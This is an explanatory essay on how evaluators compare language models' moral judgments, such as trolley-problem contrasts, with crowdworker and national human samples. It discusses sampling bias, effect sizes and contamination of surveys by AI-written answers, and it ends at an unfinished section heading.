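# Contrasts and absolute levels in evaluations of language models' moral judgment

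## Contrasts, levels and the people they are measured against

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them moral questions, and researchers have built a range of tests to measure how closely the answers resemble human ones. Usually, a researcher takes a short moral case, asks the model whether the act in it is acceptable, and compares the reply with what a group of people said about the same case. Much of the material already existed, because moral psychologists had been putting such cases to people for decades.

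A model can judge as people do in two senses. It can change its answer where people change theirs, for instance by objecting more when the harm is deliberate, or it can give the same answer that people give. A model can do either without the other, and which people it is compared with usually matters much more for the second.

### One dilemma in two versions

The standard example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of killing one person to save five in the switch version but disapprove in the footbridge version. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) set out to explain this pattern in *Pushing Moral Buttons*.

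An item is one case, story or statement that people and models judge. A level is the answer to a single item. It can be the share of people who say "acceptable", a mean rating, or a majority label, which is the verdict that most people chose. Greene and colleagues collected both yes-or-no answers and ratings on a nine-point scale. A contrast is the difference between the answers to two items that are versions of the same case and differ in one feature.

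The "one feature" condition is hard to meet, and the switch and footbridge versions don't meet it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out two differences in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. At the switch, the one death is a foreseen side effect of saving the five, while on the footbridge it is the means of saving them. Pushing also takes personal force, meaning that the agent does the harm with their own muscles. Either difference could produce the gap between the two versions.

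Greene and colleagues used more closely matched pairs. In one version the agent pushes the victim off the bridge with a pole, and in another he stands in the same place and hits a switch that drops the victim through a trapdoor. In both, the death is a means to an end, the agent is equally close and his hands never touch the victim, so only the muscular force differs. People rated pushing with the pole 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable. Using bare hands instead of the pole made no significant difference, and neither did moving the trapdoor switch further away. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare versions and make their answers consistent.

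A percentage in a study of people counts individuals, while a model's percentage normally counts repeated runs of that model. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), for example, each percentage rests on 100 runs of one wording of the trolley or footbridge case, so a model at 60% said yes in 60 of those runs. Other studies take one verdict per model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gives single verdicts from five frontier models, each with a confidence rating out of five, and the models split on the footbridge case. With single verdicts, a contrast in the verdict itself can show only whether it changed.

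Most tests have many items, so researchers need a way to summarize the results. The agreement rate is the share of items on which the model gives the majority label. The average error is the average distance, in points, between the model's level and the people's. A correlation across items measures how closely the model's levels rise and fall with the people's.

Correlations are easy to misread because a model can match the differences between human judgments and still get their absolute levels wrong. Averaged over countries, Awad and colleagues found that 81% of participants would sacrifice one person at the switch, 72% in a "loop" version where the body on the side track stops the trolley, and 51% on the footbridge. A model that chose the sacrifice 61%, 52% and 31% of the time would have a correlation of 1.0 with these results, but it would be 20 points too low on every item and give the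 majority verdict on only two of the three.

### Who the people are

All of these comparisons need a reference sample, the people with whom a researcher compares the model. Often they are crowdworkers, people who choose to take paid tasks on an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). MTurk, which Amazon described as a marketplace for small jobs from checking data to answering surveys, was for years a popular place to find them. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), but researchers still use judgments collected there.

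Volunteers select themselves. As Cornesse and Maslovskaya (2023) explain in *Nonprobability Online Survey Samples*, some members of the population are more likely to volunteer than others, and the researcher doesn't know by how much. A large sample doesn't fix this problem. Awad and colleagues had 70,000 participants, all visitors to a website that had gone viral, and estimated that a third of them were young, college-educated men.

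A probability sample avoids self-selection at the start because the researcher draws names or addresses at random. Brick (2014) defines it as a sample in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, describe one American panel that recruits by random telephone dialling or random addresses and gives internet access to people who lack it. People can still decline to answer. Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, say that probability sampling reduces the resulting error but does not remove it.

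A quota-matched sample sits in between. The Government Analysis Function's *Quota sampling guidance* (2018) gives the example of an interviewer who has to find fixed numbers of men and women, or of people in different age groups. Prolific sells "representative" samples of this kind for the United Kingdom and the United States. The standard version crosses five age brackets, five ethnic groups and two sexes, which makes 50 cells, and Prolific fills them mainly on a first-come, first-served basis. The sample resembles the country on age, sex and ethnicity, but the participants in each cell are still people who signed up for Prolific and took a place before the cell filled. If they are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five than other people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, the quotas won't correct for it.

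Probability samples and quota-matched samples can both count as national samples, since both are meant to represent a country's adults. Both are also called "nationally representative". Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix use the phrase for samples that come mostly from the randomly recruited panel, while *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it for samples that commercial panels recruited to match census estimates.

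Survey researchers have a rule of thumb that describing a population requires a probability sample, while volunteers are often enough for studying how one variable affects another. Coppock and McClellan (2019) endorse it in *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*. Because a level describes a population and a contrast measures an effect, the rule suggests that evaluators who compare a model with people need a probability sample for levels but can often use volunteers for contrasts. The rule has exceptions, and Coppock and McClellan mention a sample of Xbox users that produced accurate estimates, but it is the right starting assumption.

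### A change of sample that leaves the contrast alone

Suppose a researcher has answers to the switch and push cases from crowdworkers, a national sample and a model. The numbers here are invented.

| | Switch acceptable | Push acceptable | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| National sample | 47% | 27% | 20 points |
| Model | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The contrast between the two cases is 20 points in every row, so the claim that the model distinguishes them as strongly as people do holds for either human sample.

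The agreement rate does not fare so well. Most crowdworkers accept the switch and reject the push, and so does the model, which therefore agrees with the majority on 2 of 2 items. In the national sample the majority rejects both. The model now agrees on 1 of 2. Its average error rises as well, from 5 points to 13. The model has not changed, and the national sample differs from the crowdworkers only in being 8 points stricter across the board. (The correlation is 1.0 in both comparisons, but with two items a correlation can hardly be anything except 1 or −1.)

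The effect of a shift on majority labels depends on how close opinion on each item is to an even split. An 8-point shift flips the label on the switch case, because 55% is close to half, but not on the push case. It would change few labels in a test made up of items on which nearly everyone agrees. A national sample could also make the model look better. If the sample had been 5 points more permissive than the crowdworkers, the average error would have dropped to zero.

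Acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several varies with age and country. Hannikainen, Machery and Cushman (2018), in *Is Utilitarian Sacrifice Becoming More Morally Permissible?*, found that older people are less inclined to accept such sacrifices, so a young sample will tend to set the level too high. According to The Irish Times' *Would you kill one person to save five?*, 61% of participants in the United States in Awad and colleagues' data endorsed the footbridge sacrifice, compared with 32% of those in China. A benchmark based on majority labels would therefore mark "push" as correct if it took them from the American participants and wrong if it took them from the Chinese participants.

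McNair, Okan and colleagues (2019), in *Age differences in moral judgment*, provide something close to a real version of the table. They gave 26 dilemmas to 302 American MTurk workers, about half aged 18 to 25 and half 55 to 81. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, the younger group averaged 3.26 and the older group 2.69, a difference in level of nearly 0.6. Both groups rated harm as a side effect more acceptable than harm as a means, the younger by about 0.5 points and the older by about 0.4, and the two contrasts did not differ significantly. However, the means and side-effect dilemmas were different stories, so the contrast is loose, and older people who work on MTurk may not resemble older people who do not.

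### When the contrast moves too

Contrasts generalize well from one sample to another when they are about the same size in everyone. When their size differs between groups (effect heterogeneity), the measured contrast depends on the mix of groups in the sample.

Take another invented case. Switching from a side effect to a means lowers acceptance by 30 points among people under 40 and by 10 points among older people. The contrast in a whole sample is the average of the two, weighted by how many people of each age it contains:

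- 80% under 40: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points
- 40% under 40: 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 points

Suppose a model shows an effect of 22 points. That is weaker than the effect in the younger sample but stronger than the effect in the older one, so whether the researcher reports that the model reacts more weakly or more strongly than people depends on the sample used for comparison. All three effects point the same way, so either sample supports the claim that means matter to the model, as they do to people.

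The age mixes in this example are plausible. In one experiment run on both kinds of sample, 480 of 587 MTurk participants (82%) were aged 18 to 39, compared with 139 of 396 (35%) in the national sample, according to Coppock and colleagues' supplementary appendix. The 20-point gap between age groups is speculative. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix found mostly small differences of this sort in experiments on social and political attitudes.

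The gap between the two samples is the difference in age mix multiplied by the difference in effects, here 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, so it disappears if either difference is zero. More generally, Coppock and McClellan say that a characteristic biases the estimated effect when it is related to both the size of the effect and the likelihood of joining the sample. They also describe reweighting as a remedy. In this example, a researcher who knows each participant's age and the country's age mix can reweight the crowdworkers to 40% under 40 and recover the 18 points. This works only for characteristics that somebody measured, and it assumes that older crowdworkers react as other older people do.

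The direction of the effect can reverse only if some group reacts the opposite way, because an average of positive numbers is always positive. If the older people in the example became 25 points *more* accepting, the younger sample would show an effect of 19 points and the older one an effect of −3. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that such reversals are uncommon for trolley cases, at least between countries. Participants in all 42 countries endorsed sacrifice most at the switch, less in the loop version and least on the footbridge. The gap between switch and loop was small and fairly uniform, but the gap between loop and footbridge was about twice as large and varied a good deal from country to country. Whether a model's gap is "as large as people's" would therefore depend on which people the researcher compared it with.

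Floor and ceiling effects can hide a contrast completely. When a model answers no in all 100 runs of both versions, the measured difference is zero, even if a finer scale would have detected one. McNair and colleagues guarded against this with human participants by avoiding dilemmas that most people had accepted or most had rejected.

### Three kinds of conclusion

Claims about a model's moral judgment come in three kinds. Some are about the direction of an effect, for example that a model, like people, objects more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect. Some compare the size of the effect in the model with its size in people. Others are about a level, for example that a model gives the same verdict as most people or comes within five points of their average.

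In data from two unusual groups, the direction of the contrast is the same, but its size and the absolute levels differ. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 63% accepted or leaned towards turning the trolley (PhilPeople's *Trolley problem*) and 22% towards pushing the man (PhilPeople's *Footbridge*). Among the web visitors in Awad and colleagues' study, the figures were 81% and 51%. Both groups favoured turning the trolley more than pushing the man, so a claim about direction holds against either. The gap is 41 percentage points for the philosophers and 30 for the visitors, so a model with a gap of 35 would show a weaker contrast than the philosophers but a stronger one than the visitors. Most philosophers were against pushing the man, while a slim majority of visitors were for it. Some of the difference between the groups may come from the answer options, since philosophers could also say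 that they were undecided or that the question was unclear, and over a fifth gave some answer other than push or don't push.

A test's format doesn't determine whether it supports conclusions about contrasts or levels. A benchmark can contain carefully matched pairs, such as the switch and push versions of the trolley problem, but score each answer separately against its majority label. Its result is then about levels, because the score doesn't use the pairing. The researcher could measure the contrast by subtracting one answer from the other.

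A researcher can also take cases that weren't written as pairs, code their features, and compare the averages. The average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability of a choice when one attribute of a case changes, extends this method to cases that vary in many attributes at once. Greene and colleagues used the simpler version on 19 dilemmas from an earlier study, which people had rated on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. Side-effect dilemmas averaged 0.67 points higher than means dilemmas when neither involved personal force, and 1.61 points higher when both did. The stories also differ in ways that weren't coded, so these contrasts are rougher than the one between the pole and the trapdoor.

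## What changes when a national sample replaces crowdworkers

Political scientists have done most of the direct work on this question. They run the same experiment on MTurk workers and on a national sample, then compare the results. Typically, some participants read an extra argument, a piece of information or a different wording. The effect is a contrast in the sense used here, because it is the difference between their average answer and the other participants'.

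### Political experiments run twice

In *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2016) ran 20 experiments on both MTurk and a population-based sample, and found considerable similarity between many of the effects. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.75, a figure that Coppock (2018) obtained privately from Mullinix and colleagues and reports in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*.

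Coppock's study covers 12 experiments that other researchers had first run on probability samples, most of them national. In 2015 Coppock repeated them on MTurk with almost identical materials, paying workers a dollar for five to ten minutes. The topics included gun control, immigration, the death penalty, free trade and health care. To put the effects on one scale, Coppock divided each by the standard deviation of the control group's answers. Across 40 pairs of original and MTurk effects, the correlation was 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original samples, 18 were also significant on MTurk, all in the same direction as the originals.

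For three of the experiments (ten effects), Coppock also used a fresh national sample. The MTurk effects correlated at 0.96 with the fresh national effects and 0.90 with the original national effects, while the two sets of national effects correlated at only 0.85. Ten effects are too few to rank these correlations, but a gap of several years may affect results as much as the switch from a random sample to volunteers.

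As with levels, a high correlation doesn't show that the effects are equally large. *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Peyton, Huber and Coppock, 2021) reports that the median MTurk effect in Coppock's study was 66% of the original. Some of that shrinkage probably isn't due to MTurk. Journals favour large effects, so the first published estimate tends to be too high, and a repeat on any sample tends to come out lower.

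Krupnikov and Levine (2014) found a weaker match when they compared MTurk with a sample from the polling company YouGov, using treatments they expected to affect some groups more than others. Coppock calculated a correlation of 0.41 from their data, and found that their statistical routine had overstated the significance of many differences between the samples. That weakens the case against any particular experiment, but the correlation is still low, as one would expect if samples disagree because treatments affect some groups more than others.

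### Why the effects usually match

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix combined experiments from the two larger projects into 27 pairs, with 101,745 individual responses, and tried to explain why results from MTurk and national samples matched. The results could match because people react in much the same way whoever they are, or because groups react differently but in ways unrelated to who joins MTurk. The first explanation would be much more reassuring, since under the second, reactions in the next experiment might depend on a characteristic that does distinguish MTurk workers.

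They divided the participants into 16 groups by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, and estimated the effect in each group. In every group, experiments that had large effects in the national samples also had large effects on MTurk.

Within each experiment, the groups with the largest effects in the national sample were usually not the groups with the largest effects on MTurk. If women really reacted more strongly than men to a particular argument, for example, they should have done so in both samples. The estimates for different groups were also close to the experiment's overall average. Both patterns would be expected if most of the apparent differences between groups were noise, so Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix concluded that low effect heterogeneity was the main reason for the match between the samples.

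The effects for the same group differed significantly between the two samples in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%), where chance alone would produce about 20. The two samples never both showed a significant effect with opposite signs.

There is also no simple correction factor for effect size. When they related the national effects to the MTurk effects, the slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.01, depending on the group. A slope below 1 means the national effect is smaller, the reverse of what one would expect from the 66% figure. However, all but one of the confidence intervals included 1, so the safest reading is that such effects are about equally large in the two kinds of sample, though the estimates are imprecise.

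Dividing people by age or party can't reveal variation along unmeasured characteristics, so Coppock used a test that looks for variation in people's reactions whatever its source. It found variation in 1 of 40 comparisons in the original samples and in 8 of 40 on MTurk. The MTurk samples were mostly larger, so the test could detect smaller differences there, but 8 of 40 is still more than one would like.

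These results may not fully carry over to moral judgment. Most of the experiments tried to shift opinions about policy, and they shifted them by around 0.2 standard deviations. The gap between judgments of turning a trolley and of pushing a man is several times larger. Larger effects have more room to differ between groups in absolute terms without disappearing.

Evidence is also limited for conjoint experiments, the kind that produce AMCEs, which Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix left out. In 2020, Peyton and colleagues repeated 12 older studies on quota-matched samples of Americans, including one conjoint experiment about attitudes to immigrants. All 41 of the conjoint estimates had the same sign as in the original and were on average 87% as large. This is encouraging for AMCEs, but it comes from a single experiment that didn't involve MTurk.

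### Moral contrasts in different kinds of sample

The best evidence on moral contrasts comes from *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Participants in each sample took about half of the tests. Three of the findings are moral contrasts that researchers have since tested on language models.

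The first, redirecting a runaway train or pushing a man in front of it, is much like the switch and footbridge pair. The second is better matched. In both versions, someone diverts the trolley onto a looping side track, where a man will die. His body stops the trolley in one version, and a heavy object behind him stops it in the other. In the third, participants rate whether a person intentionally brought about a side effect that the person knew would happen but didn't care about. The side effect is harmful in one version and helpful in the other.

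| Contrast | Answers to the two versions | Effect size (d) | Lab or online | Type of country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect or push | 71% and 17% "permissible" | 1.35 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Side effect or means, looping track | 64% and 53% "permissible" | 0.25 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Harmful or helpful side effect | 5.34 and 2.17 out of 7 for "intentional" | 1.75 | No clear difference | Size differs |

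Here d is the difference between the two versions in standard deviations, or an equivalent calculated from percentages. "Type of country" refers to Klein and colleagues' division of societies into "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and less WEIRD. The first contrast also varied somewhat with the type of country, but the variation was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

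The direction of the contrasts was very consistent across samples. Every sample that took the first test showed a significant difference between redirecting and pushing, and 95% showed the expected difference in intention. The looping-track contrast was significant in only 18% of samples, but none showed a significant reversal. Half of the project's samples had fewer than 100 people, too few to detect an 11-point gap reliably. An evaluator who compared a model with only one of these samples could easily conclude that people don't draw the distinction.

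Across the 28 findings, larger effects tended to vary more in size from sample to sample. The looping-track contrast, the smallest of the three, varied no more than chance would predict. The other two varied more than that, and the intention contrast varied the most.

Klein and colleagues compared lab participants with online participants, rather than crowdworkers with national samples. Their participants were 22 or 23 years old on average, and almost two-thirds were women. The setting made little difference to these mostly young volunteers, but that result doesn't show how a 60-year-old who has never taken a psychology test would answer.

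Crowdworkers may show a different effect size from the general public because many of them have probably seen the trolley problem before. Klein and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the task. The gap between redirecting and pushing was 1.47 standard deviations among those who didn't and 1.20 among those who did. Suppose that 80% of crowdworkers and 30% of the general public know the problem (both figures are guesses). The two samples would then differ by about 0.5 × 0.27, or 0.14 standard deviations. That is roughly a tenth of the effect, which is enough to matter for a close comparison of sizes but far too small to change the direction. For the looping track, familiarity made almost no difference (0.27 against 0.24).

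Peyton and colleagues also tested the intention contrast in a national sample, recruiting about 1,000 Americans a week through Lucid, a marketplace for survey respondents, with quotas that approximated the census. Participants again judged harmful side effects to be more intentional than helpful ones, but the effect was smaller than in earlier studies. Outside the conjoint experiment, all the other effects that Peyton and colleagues retested were also smaller, and those in the same direction as before averaged 49% of their earlier size.

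They suspect that many participants weren't paying attention. If a fifth of the participants answered at random, true shares of 71% and 17% would show up as 67% and 24%, and the contrast would shrink from 54 points to 43. Careless answers weaken a contrast without reversing it, and they can do so in a national online sample as well as on MTurk.

In cross-national studies, too, the direction of effects is more consistent than their size. Awad and colleagues found the same order of cases in every country, but the size of the loop–footbridge gap varied even among the countries with the most participants, so small samples can't explain the variation. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments in 45 countries. Personal force made harm less acceptable in all three groups of countries (Western, Eastern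 and Southern). Greene and colleagues had also found that personal force matters more when the harm is intended. Bago and colleagues confirmed this in the Western group, but in the other two the result depended on which participants they excluded.

Nobody seems to have run the same trolley or side-effect contrast on both MTurk workers and a national probability sample. Awad and colleagues mention one survey that gave trolley cases to random samples of 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia and found the usual preference for the switch over the loop. This is some evidence that the direction of the contrast holds in random samples, but its size has not been directly compared with the size among MTurk workers.

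The closest available evidence concerns a choice about lives rather than a judgment of right and wrong. In a classic problem about a disease outbreak, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or deaths. Coppock and McClellan found that MTurk workers, a quota-matched Lucid sample and the students in the original study all took the gamble more often when the outcomes were described as deaths. The size of the shift differed substantially between the three groups, and none was a national probability sample.

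A crowdworker sample is good enough for claims about the direction of a contrast. A model that rates pushing someone in front of a trolley as worse than redirecting the trolley would almost certainly match the direction of a national sample's judgments too. But a claim that the model's contrast is 10% or 20% larger than people's could easily depend on the sample.

### Levels

Absolute levels are harder to defend, because crowdworkers clearly differ from the public. Coppock and McClellan compared MTurk and Lucid samples with the 2012 American National Election Study (ANES), a large academic survey. The MTurk workers were markedly more liberal than the other two samples, and 60% were women, compared with 51% of the population. Lucid was closer than MTurk to the ANES on nine of 11 demographic measures and on all five personality traits in a standard short test. The personality result is more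 surprising, because Lucid's quotas don't cover personality.

None of these are moral ratings, and direct evidence on those is thin. No published study appears to give the same dilemmas to crowdworkers and to a national probability sample and report the gap in points. One can still estimate how large some parts of the gap might be.

Age is the easiest difference to account for. In McNair and colleagues' study, MTurk workers under 26 and those over 54 differed by 0.57 points. The share of participants under 40 in the MTurk and national samples described earlier differed by 47 percentage points. Multiplying the two (0.47 × 0.57) suggests that crowdworkers would look about 0.27 points more permissive than the country purely because they are younger. The true figure is probably lower, because people aged 26 to 54 presumably fall between the two groups in permissiveness.

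Political differences between crowdworkers and the public would, by themselves, produce only a small error in an average rating, and its direction would depend on the item. Klein and colleagues asked people how relevant various concerns are to deciding whether something is right or wrong. Participants on the political right gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity (a correlation of 0.14), and those on the left gave more weight to harm and fairness (0.13). If crowdworkers were half a standard deviation further left than the public, they would rate loyalty, authority and purity about 0.07 standard deviations too low, and harm and fairness about 0.07 too high. The original study of this question found stronger correlations, 0.25 and 0.21, which would make the errors a little over 0.1.

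Both errors are the kind that weighting removes, since age and ideology are easy to measure. The main uncertainty is how much error remains afterwards. Levay, Freese and Druckman (2016) compared MTurk with a probability sample. Coppock and McClellan cite them as showing that the two samples look quite different descriptively, but that the correlations among people's answers become similar after a little statistical adjustment. Similar correlations don't guarantee similar levels, however. A weighted MTurk sample could reproduce the link between age and permissiveness and still be too permissive at every age.

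The trolley problem shows how far levels can move when researchers change both the people and the question.

| | Redirect | Push | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study repeated by Klein and colleagues | 89% | 11% | 78 points |
| Klein and colleagues | 71% | 17% | 54 points |
| Awad and colleagues | 81% | 51% | 30 points |

The majority label for pushing is "no" in the first two rows and, just barely, "yes" in the third. The samples can't explain all of this difference, because the questions differed too. Klein and colleagues asked whether the act was permissible, while Awad and colleagues showed pictures and asked what the man in the story should do. All three groups also consisted largely of volunteers or students, so none of the rows shows how a national sample would answer. The table gives reason for caution about the size of the contrast as well as the levels, because the largest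 contrast is more than twice the smallest and only the direction is the same in all three rows.

Results from a national sample also depend on which nation is sampled. Awad and colleagues found that the United States was among the Western countries most willing to endorse a sacrifice. Acceptance was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones (the correlation was 0.67 for the switch case), so the differences between countries are unlikely to be just noise. Replacing American crowdworkers with a perfect sample of American adults would give a much better description of Americans, but it might not describe people in general any better.

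A perfect sample is also impossible, because people decline to answer. Coppock cites a 9% response rate for telephone surveys, so weighting has to correct for a lot of nonresponse.

Occasionally the level replicates but the contrast doesn't, which reverses the usual pattern. In a 2010 experiment with an online sample of Americans, corrections reduced belief in a false rumour that a health care law would create "death panels". Coppock and McClellan repeated the experiment on Lucid in 2016. Average belief without a correction was almost the same, −0.17 compared with −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the corrections had much less effect. Coppock and McClellan think opinions about the law had hardened in the meantime. Moral views about newer subjects, such as self-driving cars, might also harden in six years, though views about trolleys are less likely to.

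### Answers written by AI

All of this assumes that the people in the reference sample wrote their own answers, which researchers had reason to doubt even before chatbots. Coppock and McClellan recall that in late 2018, researchers learned that many MTurk responses were fraudulent or even came from bots. Those bots were crude, and researchers quickly built tools to catch them.

Survey answers generated by language models are much harder to detect. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys while keeping up a consistent persona. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which shows that such evasion is possible but not how often it happens. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants on a popular research platform, and 34%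 said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. They also found that answers written by models were more alike than answers written by people. A moral rating takes one click, so participants have less reason to ask a chatbot for help with it than with a paragraph of text, but anyone who automates the whole survey will automate the ratings too.

For most research, AI-written answers are a source of error like any other. For research that compares models with people, they push the result in a particular direction, because part of the human sample is now a model. Suppose that a share *a* of the answers comes from AI and that the AI answers as the tested model does. The measured level is then

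(1 − *a*) × people's level + *a* × model's level

and the measured gap between the model and "people" is only (1 − *a*) times the true gap. If 15% of the answers come from AI, a true gap of 20 points will look like 17.

AI answers in a sample can flip the majority label. Suppose 44% of people find an act acceptable and the model always does. If AI answers make up 15% of the sample, the measured share is 0.85 × 44 + 15, or about 52%. The label changes from "unacceptable" to "acceptable", and the model is scored as agreeing with the majority when it actually disagrees.

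The same contamination can also distort contrasts. If people show a contrast of 54 points and the model shows one of 100, contamination would raise the human contrast to about 61, whereas random answers would lower it. An evaluator can't tell from the size of a contrast alone which problem a sample has, and a sample with both might look normal.

Survey answers written by a different AI from the model under test will still raise measured agreement if the two models are closer to each other than the tested model is to people. This is plausible when developers train their models on similar text and in similar ways. Where the two models disagree, the AI answers could lower measured agreement.

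The risk of chatbot answers depends heavily on when researchers collected the data. Judgments that MTurk workers gave before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are very unlikely to contain them. For newer data, a randomly recruited panel offers some protection. Its members answer online and could use a chatbot, but nobody can sign up at will or register many automated accounts. If a model agreed less with such a panel than with crowdworkers, the reason could be that the public holds different moral views from crowdworkers, or that some of the crowdworker accounts were automated.

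## Tests of whether models respond to intention and personal force

Several research teams have run moral psychologists' experiments on language models to see whether the models show the same contrasts as people. The earlier tests used models from 2022 and 2023 that developers have since replaced, so their results are weak evidence about current chatbots. But researchers still use similar designs, and still have trouble comparing the size of an effect in a model with its size in people.

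### Avoidable harm and harm as a means

Dilemmas from psychology labs are carefully controlled, but there aren't many of them. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 fill in a template so that they could have both control and quantity. Each scenario has eight versions, which cross three features:

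- The harm is a means to the good outcome, or a side effect.
- The harm is avoidable, or it would happen whatever the agent did.
- The agent causes the harm by acting, or fails to stop someone else from causing it.

Fränken and colleagues tested 10 of the full set's 50 scenarios (80 of 400 items), all with mild harms. In one, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will temporarily deprive residents of it. In the inevitable version, the city has ordered construction that would close the park anyway. In the omission version, the renovation is a colleague's project and Noor doesn't prevent it.

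The human reference sample was 100 people on Prolific. Each person rated 16 items for how permissible the agent's conduct was and whether the agent intended the harm, which gave 20 ratings per item. The table shows how the ratings changed, with 95% credible intervals.

| Change in the story | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect becomes means | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
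| Inevitable harm becomes avoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Omission becomes action | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

The first two rows match what Fränken and colleagues predicted. They report no credible effect for the third, although the interval for permissibility excludes zero. That estimate is in the opposite direction from their prediction, with people slightly more lenient towards action.

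GPT-4 answered each item 20 times and Claude 2.1 answered each five times. Both models gave lower permissibility ratings and higher intention ratings when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable, and neither showed a clear difference between action and omission. The intention ratings are the weaker evidence, because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating available. Fränken and colleagues claim that the effects run in the same direction in models and people, but not that the models' effects are as large.

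With a national sample, the conclusion about avoidable harm would very probably hold. The conclusion about means and side effects is less secure because the human effect is so small. If the effects shrank by half, as they did on average in most of Peyton and colleagues' retests, and the precision stayed the same, the effect of avoidability on permissibility would be −0.12, with an interval from about −0.19 to −0.05. The effect of means would be about −0.05, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.02. An evaluator might then report that the models draw a distinction that people don't, even though people's ratings still leaned in the same direction.

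The stories may be more of a problem than the sample. GPT-4 couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions at once, so Fränken and colleagues had it write them separately. The two versions can therefore differ in incidental ways, while the avoidable and inevitable versions share nearly all their text. A separate group of 80 Prolific participants found the harms about equally bad in the means and side-effect versions, which makes this less of a concern. It is also debatable whether Noor's harm is a means. The builders may need the park to be closed, but the residents' disappointment doesn't help with the renovation. Readers who noticed this would see a side effect in both versions, and the contrast would shrink in any sample.

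Fränken and colleagues suggest other reasons for the weak effects. Readers may assume that someone else would have renovated the park if Noor hadn't, which would make the avoidable harm seem closer to inevitable. They may also see failing to stop a colleague as different from failing to stop a runaway trolley.

### When every run gives the same answer

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, reran 14 of the 28 Many Labs 2 studies on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 runs per study. The results can be compared directly with those from Klein and colleagues' large pool of mostly young volunteers. In six of the 14 studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a key question, which made the planned analysis impossible. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect because the model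 answered matters of opinion as if there were a right answer.

The trolley study was one of the six.

| | Redirect "permissible" | Push "permissible" | Contrast | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original study | 89% | 11% | 78 points | 2.50 |
| People, Klein and colleagues | 71% | 17% | 54 points | 1.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 0% | 36 points | Undefined |

To see why the last cell is empty of a number, take a common way of calculating d from yes-or-no answers:

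d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

The odds ratio is the odds of "permissible" for redirecting divided by the odds for pushing. For Klein and colleagues' participants, the odds are 0.71/0.29 = 2.45 and 0.17/0.83 = 0.20. The ratio is about 12, which gives d = 1.37, close to the published figure. The model's odds for pushing are zero, so its ratio is undefined.

The model's contrast still clearly runs in the same direction as people's, but whether it is weaker or stronger depends on the scale. In percentage points, it is weaker than in either group of people. But if just one of the 1,030 runs had called pushing permissible, d would have been about 3.5, which is stronger than in either group. The choice of scale therefore matters more here than the choice of human sample, and an evaluator who reports only one scale can easily miss this.

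The absolute levels lead to a different conclusion from the contrast. Most people accept redirecting the trolley, but GPT-3.5 rejected it in 64% of runs. A national sample would have to be more than 21 points stricter than Klein and colleagues' participants for a majority to reject it too, and a change of sample alone seems unlikely to produce so large a difference.

Park and colleagues checked whether the unanimous answer on pushing depended on their prompt. When they reversed the order of the answer options, over 99% of the runs still called pushing impermissible. They also had the model answer as people with randomly chosen characteristics, such as a 50-year-old Black Christian woman with an advanced degree, and all 982 of those runs called it impermissible. A simulated population like this would be a poor substitute for a real one, whatever its demographic mix.

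Park and colleagues' version of the test with harmful and helpful side effects gave much less stable results. The model rated how much blame or praise a company chairman deserved. With the options in the original order, it chose the maximum blame for the harmful side effect in every run and the maximum praise for the helpful one in 99% of runs. With the order reversed, it still chose the maximum blame in 94% of runs, but it chose no praise at all in 96%. The contrast went from almost nothing to almost the largest the scale allows. Because the result depended so heavily on the order of the options, even the best human sample could not settle whether this model judged side effects as people do.

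Unlike GPT-3.5, some later models don't always disapprove of pushing, as the split among five frontier models showed. The same statistical problem can still arise with any model that gives the same answer every time.

### Why effects look larger in models

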